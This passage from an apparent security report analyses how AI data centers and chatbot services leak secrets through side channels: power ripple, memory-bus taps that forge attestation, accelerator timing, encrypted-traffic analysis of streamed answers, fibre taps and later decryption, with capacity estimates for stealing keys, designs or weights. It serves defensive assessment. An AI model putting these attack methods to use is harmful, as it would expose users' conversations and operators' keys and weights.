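All three studies predate today's liquid-cooled AI racks. The simulated racks drew at most 5 kilowatts each, compared with over 100 for one of Nvidia's GB200 racks. In the voltage test, the three target tenants had a combined limit of 1.3 kilowatts, not much more than a single H100 and its share of the server's other hardware use.

Liquid cooling weakens the first two signals, because less hot air reaches a neighbor and the fans move less air. Some noise and heat may remain where air-cooled equipment stands beside the computing racks, as at Meta's site. In an air-cooled hall, enclosing the aisles to keep hot and cold air apart works well against the thermal method. With 99% of the hot air contained, the tenant in Islam and colleagues' simulation did only slightly better than chance. Varying the temperature of the supply air hardly helped, because the filter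 could estimate that too.

There is no similarly cheap way to hide noise. An operator could run every fan at full speed constantly, but this wastes a lot of energy, and at a colocation site the tenants control the fans. Islam and colleagues write that loudspeakers imitating servers would confuse a listener but not fully hide the signal.

Liquid cooling does not remove voltage ripples, because AI servers still need power supplies. Training might even be easier to follow than ordinary work because its load pulses rhythmically. *Rented Oscillations* (2026), a study of tenants who deliberately synchronize their loads, models a shared data center as pulsing training runs on top of a nearly constant load from other work. A tenant who only passively monitored the voltage would encounter the same mixture.

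Islam and Ren analyzed the voltage in one-second segments, which would blur a training rhythm of about one step per second. Shorter segments should work, because a tenth of a second is enough to separate frequencies 10 cycles per second apart, and the frequencies of the tenants' power supplies differed by thousands of cycles per second. A neighbor might therefore see the rhythm that a facility's power meter can show, without access to the meter. Nobody appears to have tried this on AI servers.

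The wiring is a more serious obstacle. In the large data centers that Islam and Ren describe, tenants share distribution units of 40 to 200 kilowatts. One GB200 rack would use most of such a unit's capacity, so an AI tenant might have no neighbors on it, and the ripple would have to travel through more equipment to reach another tenant. The researchers could only simulate a large site, using 50 slightly varied copies of their recordings, and found that the method became a bit less accurate. In that design, the spy would also need racks in three different parts of the power system.

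Separate power equipment for each tenant is therefore a good defence, and large AI tenants may get it without asking. Filters can weaken the ripple but not remove it completely. Supplying the servers with direct current would make the switching circuit in each server unnecessary, though in 2018 Islam and Ren didn't expect the industry to make such an expensive change soon. None of these defences works against the hosting company, which already meters its tenants' power to enforce their contracts.

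### Taps on the memory bus

A hosting company also has physical access to the hardware. Confidential computing is meant to protect data from the machine's owner, using processor features that keep the data encrypted or isolated while it is in use. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts data before sending it over the memory bus, the wires to the separate memory modules, so someone who taps those wires should learn nothing useful.

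*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that even when the data is encrypted, a tap on the memory bus reveals which memory addresses the processor uses, because the addresses travel unencrypted. They can reveal a secret if the choice of address depends on it. For example, a language model looks up each piece of a user's text in a table, so on an ordinary processor the addresses could in principle reveal the text.

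Two attacks in 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploited a weakness in the encryption itself. Modern server processors use a deterministic method:

ciphertext = encryption of (data, address) under a fixed key

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times. Suppose a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, and a listener records the ciphertexts K, K, Q, K. The listener can't decrypt them but knows that the third answer differed from the others. If the listener learns from another source that the first answer was "yes", they can work out the rest. With more possible values, the listener can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. This only works for data with few possible values, but some cryptographic calculations produce intermediate values of this kind, and these can reveal a key.

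Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap to extract an SGX attestation key. A processor uses this key to sign a statement that it is genuine and is protecting the customer's program. Customers check the statement before sending any secrets. With the key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). WireTap only read from the bus, while Battering RAM, another attack from the same period, actively redirected memory addresses.

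The equipment for WireTap cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, put the cost of earlier memory taps at about $170,000. They extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and recovered more secrets:

- an Intel key that let them forge attestation for both SGX and TDX, taken from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted
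- a private key from a machine in the Secret blockchain network, which gave them the network's master key
- signing keys from a virtual machine that AMD's SEV-SNP was protecting

The attackers also presented an Nvidia GPU's attestation from another computer as their own, without tapping the GPU. This let them run AI work without protection while appearing to have it. It is the most important result for AI companies, because a company that sends a model only to machines with valid attestation could send it to a fake one. The thief would then get all the weights at once instead of collecting them from a bus. The tapped processor doesn't have to be in the company's building, because a forged attestation can come from any computer.

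TEE.fail combines a passive tap with active control of the machine's software. The tap could observe only one of the machine's 16 or more memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. They also controlled the pace of the protected program. A hosting company can do the same on its own machines. A neighbor who secretly fitted a tap to someone else's server, without controlling its software, would collect much less from encrypted memory. If the server didn't encrypt its memory, the tap would read the data directly.

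It is less clear whether an attacker could read a model's weights directly from encrypted memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk mentions HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by studying ciphertexts. But large models run mainly on data-center GPUs, whose built-in memory generally has no slot where an attacker could insert a tap. The CPU beside them is still worth attacking, because it may handle the keys, the users' text and the weights on their way to the GPU.

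### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

This position is defensible if a data center's operator is honest and guards the building. Chuang and colleagues explain that the vendors designed these server features on that assumption. But many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. An AI company that rents machines from a host it trusts gets useful protection against other tenants and hackers, but one that fears the host gets much less protection than the name "confidential computing" suggests.

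An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided the underlying flaw by mixing in a value that changed with every write, so equal data gave different ciphertexts. But it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel wanted up to a terabyte for servers. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued the older version partly because it was slow. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors, so a fix has to wait for new hardware. *TEE Anchor* considers that wait unrealistic as of 2026.

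In the meantime, customers can check a machine's location as well as its claimed identity. Some services now accept attestation only from processors in known secure locations, or only from individual processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations vouch for their own machines. These checks should stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a computer at home to impersonate a data center, but they don't stop a dishonest host from tapping an approved machine.

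Someone has to open a server to insert a tap between a memory module and its slot, so tamper protection defends against this directly. Locked racks and seals make it harder to do unnoticed, and a server could erase its keys when someone opens the case. These protections achieve little against the company hosting the server if that company can reset them. A company that owns a dedicated building and employs its own guards mostly avoids this problem, though it still has to trust its staff and inspect new hardware for implants before installing it.

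### GATEBLEED and shared processors

Tenants who share a processor can learn about each other without touching the hardware. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) examines a unit in recent Intel server processors that speeds up the matrix multiplications in AI models. To save energy, the unit powers down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 when it has been idle for a while.

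The attacker runs a program on the same processor core as the victim's model and times one multiplication of its own. The multiplication is faster if the model has recently used the core's multiplication unit. The timing can reveal which of several paths the model took, but not the numbers in the calculation.

One test involved a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only some of its parts, called experts. The researchers were 100% accurate in identifying which of two experts had run when one had at least eight more layers than the other. Accuracy fell to 82% for a difference of four layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, for two. Experts in large language models are usually the same size, so this result gives little indication of whether they could be told apart.

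Another test tried to tell whether a given sentence had been in a model's training data, which could matter in a copyright lawsuit. The model stopped halfway through its 24 layers if it was already confident, as models more often are about text they were trained on. The researchers classified 81% of sentences correctly from the timing, finding 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagging 16% of the others. But the models were tiny, and the training set for the experts test had only 784 sentences.

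Like spying on a shared cache, GATEBLEED is only partly passive, because the attacker's own multiplication powers up the unit the attacker is measuring. To test a particular sentence, the attacker also has to get the model to process it. Kalyanapu and colleagues describe a remote version that uses active probing, in which the attacker sends requests and times the answers. A remote attacker who only timed the encrypted answers to other people's requests would be fully passive.

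Unlike the memory taps, GATEBLEED led to a fix. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. Keeping the unit permanently awake would close the leak but use up to 12% more power, while keeping it in its deepest sleep would slow the work by 35%. The researchers prefer to reset the unit whenever the processor switches between programs, which uses 2 to 12% more power. An AI company can also refuse to share processors with outsiders. The leak is a minor concern for large training runs, which do most of their arithmetic on GPUs.

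## Network traffic and fibre links

Encryption hides the content of a message, but anyone who can record the traffic on a cable still learns each message's size, timing and direction. Researchers have used such recordings to work out what people were asking chatbots about, often very accurately in laboratory tests. We know much less about what a listener could learn about a training run, because nobody appears to have published measurements from a real cluster. A listener can also keep the recording and decrypt it years later if someone breaks the encryption, which became a more pressing worry in December 2026.

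### What encryption leaves visible

Most internet connections use an encryption system called TLS. The two computers first agree on a secret key with a public-key method such as RSA, then encrypt the data itself with a faster cipher such as AES. The ciphers in common use barely change the length of the data, as McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a small constant

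Even a sound cipher protects only the content of a packet. A listener can still read the addresses used to deliver each packet and record when it passes. Inferring content or activity from such details is called traffic analysis. Researchers had already used it to recognize websites, and even phrases in encrypted internet calls, before they tried it on language models.

### How streamed answers reveal their subject

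A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and chatbots usually send the tokens as they become ready. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues noticed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that this can reveal the length of every token. In some services, each message contained the whole answer so far, so the difference in size between consecutive messages was the length of the newest token.

Suppose successive messages are 103, 108, 113, 118 and 127 bytes long, and 100 bytes of each are overhead. The first token then has 3 characters, and the increases in size show that the next four have 5, 5, 5 and 9, counting the space before each word. "The test came back negative" fits this pattern, but so does "The ship sets sail tomorrow".

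To choose among such candidates, the researchers trained a language model to predict likely sentences from the lengths, using the previous sentence as context. This was easier because chatbots open many answers with stock phrases. In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the attack recovered the topic of the first sentence 54.5% of the time and came very close to its actual wording 29% of the time. For whole answers, these figures fell to 38% and 5.5%.

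The researchers used a loose standard for whether a reconstruction had the right topic. They counted it as a success when the original sentence said that alcohol can harm liver function and the reconstruction said sleep patterns instead. On traffic from real OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for first sentences ranged from 18 to 53% and was lowest where the service sent tokens in pairs.

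A listener can learn from the timing of packets even when their sizes reveal nothing. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts four drafted tokens, they arrive almost together, but if it rejects the first, it replaces that token and drafting starts again. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than text that is hard to predict.

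Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, recorded about 100 answers to each of two prompts. They could then tell almost perfectly, from timing alone, which of the two a user had sent to an open-source system. They could also identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish specific messages or infer the user's language. They also recovered phone numbers from open-source systems, but this required controlling part of the prompt, which goes beyond passive collection.

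The security expert Bruce Schneier grouped this study with two others in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier on Security, February 2026). One of them, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, describes an attack that counts the tokens produced in each round of speculative decoding. The researchers tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent; random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. With the model's randomness set low, they succeeded 78 to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding. At a higher setting, the range was 24 to 99.6%, because answers to the same prompt varied more.

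### Whisper Leak

The third study, *Whisper Leak*, tested whether someone monitoring traffic from 28 commercial models could find everyone asking about one sensitive subject. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added random spaces to the questions so that the services couldn't reuse stored results. Their classifiers used only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. The final test used 20 versions of the question that had been left out of the training data.

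The study measures each attack's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and its recall, the share of conversations about the subject that the listener flags. A single score summarizes precision across all levels of recall, with 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing. The best attack scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. However, all 100 questions ask nearly the same thing, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize one typical answer, and a broader subject could be harder to detect.

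The most alarming result concerns a listener who has to search 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project a precision of 100% for a listener who finds 5 to 20% of the target conversations. These projections are much weaker than they look. For four of the same models, precision falls to 10.5% when the listener tries to find half of the targets. That is what a single false alarm would produce in a test with 2,343 background questions, a fifth of the total:

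10,000 ÷ 2,343 ≈ 4.27 false alarms for each target conversation

precision = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

A projected precision of 100% therefore seems to mean only that no false alarm occurred among a couple of thousand questions. The true precision could be far lower, and the researchers advise interpreting the result conservatively. The attack looks more useful against a few people the listener already suspects, because far fewer innocent conversations could cause false alarms.

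Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied what else the same recordings reveal. They sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times. From the traffic, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy (10% by guessing) and the kind of request, such as coding or summarizing, with 76.7% accuracy (17% by guessing). They also recorded teams of AI agents that called a model repeatedly while working together on a task. A listener could tell which of 10 kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect the tasks from a single agent's traffic.

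The experiments used small open models on the researchers' own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list. The result for agents still matters because a company's agents may work for hours and produce far more traffic than a person typing questions. A rival who found out that the agents were mostly fixing bugs or reviewing contracts would learn something about the business.

### Padding, batching and fake packets

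A provider can add random text to each message, send several tokens at once, or mix fake packets with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o mini, which these defences protected unusually poorly. To test the random text, they compared traffic from Microsoft's service with and without it, but they only simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic.

| Defence | Attack's score without it | Attack's score with it | Cost |
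|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The defences worked better for other models. Fake packets cut the score of a size-based attack on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72%, and sending tokens in batches of at least five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But batching doesn't explain all the differences between services. The attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which already sent about four tokens at a time, but only 77.5% against Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent roughly one at a time.

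In 2024 the network company Cloudflare introduced padding in response to work by Weiss and colleagues. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences against Whisper Leak in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length to each streamed reply, and Mistral adds a similar one.

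Microsoft considers the remaining attack risk on its own service no longer practical. It is probably right about mass surveillance with the methods it tested, even though the attack scored 92.9% with padding. In the main experiment, the attack scored a similar 93.4% against the same model without padding, but its projected precision was only 2.3% for a listener who found a tenth of the targets among 10,000 times as many other conversations. Microsoft's conclusion is less convincing for a listener who watches one person for months.

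Padding also leaves the timing unchanged, so attacks like Carlini and Nasr's may still work. Sending fixed-size messages at a fixed rate would hide both size and timing, but readers would have to wait longer for their text. A user can avoid most of the leak by turning streaming off so the whole answer arrives at once, though its total length and the delay would still be visible.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a passive listener leaves no trace in the provider's records.

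### Listening at the facility's own cable

In most of this research, the listener sits near the user, for example on the same wireless network or at the internet provider. The facility's own cable carries thousands of conversations at once. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) write in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that modern companies encrypt all traffic between their own sites. If a company also combines many users' messages in one encrypted connection, a listener can no longer easily tell which packets belong to the same answer.

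The total volume of outbound traffic still indicates how much a site is producing. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each streamed token travels with about 200 bytes of overhead, so a site sending 10 gigabits of answers per second would be producing roughly 6 million tokens per second. Padding and batching make this estimate inexact, but a rival could track a service's growth from week to week without an exact count.

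Large transfers may reveal more than the steady flow of answers. After training a model, a company has to copy the weights to every site that will run it. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If several sites each received a transfer of the same unusual size within a few days, a listener could guess that a release was near and estimate the model's size. The listener would still have to guess the number format, because 2 trillion weights at 8 bits each take up the same space. Companies also move training data and backups in bulk, which would cause false alarms.

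### What training traffic could reveal

Processors exchange gradients over the back-end network at every training step, so traffic should rise and fall with the same rhythm as the power draw. Someone outside the facility could record this traffic only if the company spread one training run over several sites.

Such a link could reveal something that the power meter can't. Suppose two sites train a model together, and each sends the other its full gradient once per step. The listener can then calculate

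number of weights = bytes sent in one direction per step ÷ bytes per number

In the earlier example of a 60-megawatt site, the power readings were consistent with a trillion weights and 3.3 million tokens per step, or with 300 billion weights and 11 million tokens. At 2 bytes per number, the exchange would be 2 terabytes in the first case and 0.6 terabytes in the second, a difference that is easy to see. Someone with recordings of both power and traffic could therefore estimate the size of the model and the amount of text in each step.

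In practice the traffic would probably be less clear. Sending 2 terabytes every second takes 16 terabits per second in each direction, so a company has good reason to compress the gradients or exchange them less often than every step. The calculation would then give the wrong number of weights. The regular bursts and the interruptions when a run failed might still be visible.

All of this is inferred from how training works. No published study appears to have recorded the encrypted traffic of a large training cluster and tested what a listener could infer from it. The chatbot studies are a poor substitute because their classifiers learned from thousands of labelled recordings of a public service, and an outsider can't get such recordings of a rival's training runs.

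A tap inside the site could capture the content of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a gateway in the facility decrypts incoming traffic and sends users' text on to the servers unencrypted. They add that taps on the back-end network could directly capture the tensors, the arrays of numbers that the processors compute with. In some training methods, these include the weights, because each processor stores only part of the model and fetches the rest from others. At Meta's site, a GPU's link runs at 800 gigabits per second, fast enough to carry a trillion 16-bit weights in 20 seconds. A device recording that link would have to store 100 gigabytes per second, and someone would have to get into the building to install it.

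### Tapping a fibre

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light and, unlike a copper cable, gives off no radio signal that a distant receiver could pick up. A listener has to reach the fibre and divert some of the light, usually with a splitter, a piece of glass without electronics that sends part of the light down a second fibre. Network engineers use splitters for ordinary monitoring, and Cankaya and colleagues propose using them in equipment for treaty inspectors. A listener can also bend a fibre until some light escapes through its side.

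A tap that takes a tenth of the light weakens the signal by 0.46 dB, a loss the operator can look for. As with the telex cable at the French embassy, fitting the tap is an active step, although the listening that follows is passive.

States have long tapped cables. In the 1970s US Navy divers attached recorders to a Soviet copper cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, and the operation lasted until a former National Security Agency (NSA) employee sold the secret to the Soviets. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed that splitters in a San Francisco building were copying internet traffic into a room that he said the NSA controlled.

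In October 2013, The Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. This is the closest precedent for an AI company. Google encrypted its users' connections but had left much of the traffic between its own buildings unencrypted. It had already begun encrypting those links, and it sped up the work after the report. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated its leased fibre as private because nobody else uses it.

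### Encrypting the links

A company can encrypt a link at several levels, which differ in how much they leave visible. Ethernet's own method, MACsec, encrypts each packet separately, so a listener can still see packet sizes and timing. It adds at most 32 bytes to each packet, less than 1% of a 4,096-byte packet. Long-distance optical equipment often sends a constant stream of frames and fills them with idle data when there is nothing to transmit. Encrypting that whole stream hides the size and timing of messages and whether the link is busy.

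This makes the long links between sites fairly easy to protect. A company that leases a whole fibre gains nothing by leaving it idle, so sending a constant stream of traffic costs little beyond the equipment. The training cadence would then no longer be visible on the cable, though it might still be visible at the electricity meter.

The back-end network is much harder to encrypt because of its size. At 800 gigabits per second for each of about 83,000 GPUs, the links at Meta's site could together carry 66 petabits per second. An ordinary processor core can encrypt roughly 40 gigabits per second, so software encryption would take around 20 cores per GPU in each direction. Encryption at this speed needs dedicated circuits in the network cards, and also in the switches if they must read the packets. It also adds a small delay to every exchange while thousands of processors wait, and someone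 has to manage the keys for all these links. There seem to be no public measurements of how much encryption would slow a large training run.

It makes sense to encrypt the links that leave the operator's land first, because a stranger could reach that fibre without entering a guarded building. Inside the data halls, encryption mainly protects against staff, contractors and, in a rented building, the landlord. The operator of a facility designed to resist the most capable states would probably want encryption there too.

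### Recording now to decrypt later

An eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic today may be able to decrypt it later. A recording of a TLS connection includes the public-key exchange at its start, and anyone who later learns to solve the mathematical problem behind that exchange can calculate the key and decrypt everything that followed. Modern connections use a fresh key each time, which protects recorded traffic if the server's long-term key is later stolen, but not if someone solves the mathematical problem.

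Quantum computers have been the long-standing worry, because a sufficiently powerful one could break RSA and other widely used public-key methods. AES and similar ciphers are much less exposed. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms run on ordinary computers, but they protect only traffic sent after the switch to them.

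On December 2, 2026, the NSA advised the operators of US national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. It mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptographic systems now in use, and said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, but gave no examples.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about these discoveries. While testing unreleased models, each company had found that part of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people thought. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they have existed since the cryptography was designed. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

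The statement doesn't mention recorded traffic, and how the discoveries affect it depends on details that the companies have kept secret. A weakness in a key exchange could expose old recordings, but one that only let an attacker forge digital signatures would not, because a forged signature can deceive someone during a connection but can't decrypt a past one. If the weaknesses do affect key exchange, they are old enough that a recording from 2020 would be as vulnerable as one from last week. The companies note that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, so keeping the methods secret may give limited protection.

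These weaknesses are separate from the ones in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Until then, a listener may still be able to record some of their traffic that is encrypted with the older methods. A company that owns both ends of a link can instead install shared secret keys by hand and avoid the public-key exchange altogether, which is practical for a few links between sites but not for millions of users.

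A listener cannot record everything and has to choose what to keep. A full 100-gigabit link carries about a petabyte a day, and an exchange of 2 terabytes of gradients every second would produce about 170 petabytes a day. In 2013 The Guardian reported that GCHQ's Tempora program, which tapped fibre cables on a large scale, kept content for only three days and details such as times and addresses for 30. Storage is cheaper now, but a spy would still do better to use traffic analysis to pick out the valuable parts, such as the transfer of a finished 2-terabyte model, which fits on one disk.

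The value of recorded traffic by the time someone decrypts it depends on what it contains. Weights lose much of their value once newer models overtake them, perhaps within a year or two, so a thief would need to decrypt them soon. A password or key is useful only while it remains valid, so the operator can limit the damage by replacing it after switching to new encryption. Users' medical and legal questions can stay sensitive for decades, and the operator has no comparable way to protect conversations that someone has already recorded.

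## Whether weights, keys or designs could leak

A slow leak is enough to steal an encryption key or the outline of a model's design. Weights are so much larger that stealing them before they lose their value would require a fast leak, and no published experiment in passive listening has come close to that speed. The consultancy Gladstone AI thinks some states may be able to steal weights anyway, but it redacted most of its evidence.

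### The capacity of a channel

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably:

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz (cycles per second) of the frequency band the listener can use. S and N are the signal and noise power in that band, so S ÷ N is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number instead of in decibels. Because of the logarithm, capacity grows slowly with signal strength. When signal and noise are equally strong, each hertz carries 1 bit per second, and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise raises this only to about 10. Doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity.

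In *ODINI* (2018), a program deliberately varied a computer's magnetic field, and a sensor with a bandwidth of 50 hertz picked up the changes. The link's calculated capacity fell from 300 bits per second close to the computer to 30 farther away. At this bandwidth, a capacity of 300 requires a signal 63 times as strong as the noise (2^(300/50) − 1), and a capacity of 30 requires one about half as strong as the noise. Real links usually fall short of their capacity, and the fastest rate reported for this one is 40 bits per second.

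The formula rules out stealing a large model's weights with a power meter at the facility's gate. Ten readings a second capture at most 5 hertz of bandwidth. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is

5 × log₂(101) ≈ 33 bits per second

Over a 90-day training run, that adds up to about 32 megabytes, while a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes.

Radio emissions cover much wider bands, so the formula allows much higher data rates. A 1-gigahertz band can carry about 1,400 bits per second even if the noise is a million times as strong as the signal, and 6.7 billion if the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out stealing weights by radio. But the limit applies to all the information in the signal, and most of what a processor radiates has little to do with the values of its weights.

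### How long each secret would take

The time that a leak needs is simply

time = size of the secret in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

The table uses an assumed size of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text, for the outline of a design. That should be enough to list the main dimensions of a language model built from repeated blocks, though not every detail of its software.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 5 kilobits per second | At 300 kilobits per second |
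|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds | Under 1 millisecond |
| Outline of a design | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 2 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 70 billion weights, 8 bits each | 560 billion | 17,700 years | 3.5 years | 22 days |
| 1 trillion weights, 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 507,000 years | 101 years | 1.7 years |

These times are generous to the thief, because they assume that every bit received is correct and belongs to the secret.

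The example of 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits per second comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about checking compliance with an AI agreement. The post argues that inspectors could tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because these are too slow to move a large model or coordinate hidden training. A company protecting its keys needs a lower limit, since the same leak could carry thousands of keys in a few minutes.

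### Why covert-channel records say little about listening

The 300 kilobits per second in the table is a measured rate, but it comes from a covert channel. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos assumed that an attacker had already placed a program on the target computer and that the program could obtain the secret. The program accessed the computer's memory at different speeds, and each speed shifted part of the memory clock's radio signal to different frequencies. The channel carried 100 kilobits per second with two speeds, one for 0 and one for 1. Adding more speeds let each one stand for several bits, which raised the rate to 300 kilobits per second with less than 1% errors. The channel also worked through 15 centimeters of concrete, at 100 kilobits per second according to MIRI.

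Zhan and colleagues compared 15 covert channels in the same paper. The slowest used heat and carried 8 bits an hour, enough to send a 256-bit key in 32 hours. Fan noise carried one bit every four seconds. The previous record was 4,000 bits per second, set using the blinking light of a hard drive.

Hidden hardware can be faster still. MIRI's survey cites an experiment in which ultrasonic devices sent 17 million bits per second through about 6 centimeters of steel. At that rate, sending out a trillion-weight model would take 11 days.

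A passive listener can't expect anything like these rates. A deliberate sender picks the secret, compresses it, adds error-correcting codes and uses whichever operations produce the clearest signal. A processor doing its ordinary work does none of this, so the listener has to separate traces of the secret from everything else the chip is doing.

The closest thing to a passive rate for weights comes from *BarraCUDA*, in which Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters of 16 bits each from 10 days of recordings:

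9,564 × 16 ÷ 864,000 seconds ≈ 0.18 bits per second

This rate isn't an upper limit, because the recordings may have contained enough information to recover more. But the probe was next to the chip and the attackers knew the inputs, which made the attack easier. Stealing all 16 trillion bits of a large model within a year would require about 500,000 bits per second, nearly three million times the rate in this attack.

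### The dispute over weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights directly through a side channel, because the weights are too large and the channels too slow. Keys remain at risk, and a thief could use one to decrypt the weights or log in to a system that holds them. The report cites an experiment that extracted decryption keys from electrical emissions picked up outside the room. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, and side channels were among the subjects on which they disagreed most.

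Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, is more worried. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), Harris and Harris describe the low-bandwidth argument and reply that TEMPEST techniques may be far more advanced than most people recognize. They consider it plausible that some hostile states can take weights directly "under certain conditions". They spent a year investigating, interviewed over 100 specialists and visited a data center with former special forces operators.

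Outsiders can't check the claim, because Harris and Harris redacted the passage that should support it. They also randomized the length of the redactions, so readers can't tell how much evidence there is. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers told TIME an unredacted version of the report had circulated in the White House, but that TIME saw only a redacted one.

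They share only one piece of technical evidence, a live demonstration in which an attack reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of its hardware. They don't say that it recovered any weights. Maia and colleagues had already reconstructed complete designs in 2021 from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. The demonstration therefore supports the concern about designs, on which the two sides agree, but adds very little evidence that weights could leak.

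The claim could still be true without contradicting the low-bandwidth argument. The model might be small, or a spy might have tapped a cable that carries unencrypted weights. An accomplice's program might also be transmitting the weights, which would make the leak a covert channel. If Harris and Harris have conditions like these in mind, the two sides hardly disagree.

It would be much more surprising if a state could collect a large model's weights by radio from outside the building. Governments studied TEMPEST for decades before van Eck published anything, so a secret lead is quite possible, but it would have to be enormous. If the rate rises in proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio, as it roughly does for weak signals, a three-million-fold increase requires an improvement of 65 dB. A better receiver probably wouldn't be enough, because much of the noise comes from the chip's other circuits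 and a more sensitive receiver picks that up too. A spy could gain more from a better model of how the chip works, or from many probes inside the servers.

The analysis would be another obstacle. On the newer of their two boards, Horvath and colleagues needed about five minutes of computing for each 8-bit weight. At that rate, 70 billion weights would take roughly 670,000 years on one computer, or eight months on a million. A state with that much computing power could probably use it better to train its own model, though a secret method of analysis might be much faster.

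For large models, the argument that bandwidth is too low is therefore the stronger one, but it relies on the published record, which may lag well behind what intelligence services can do. Gladstone's claim is a reason for caution when designing a facility that has to withstand such services, but the public evidence doesn't show that anyone has the ability it describes.

### What averaging can and can't do

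The weights stay fixed during inference, so a listener could average many recordings of the same calculation. But this takes longer, and the gain never exceeds the cost. Suppose that the bandwidth is 1,000 hertz and the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal. The capacity is then

1,000 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 14 bits per second

Averaging 100 repeats makes signal and noise equally strong, but each averaged recording takes 100 times as long to collect:

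1,000 × log₂(2) ÷ 100 = 10 bits per second

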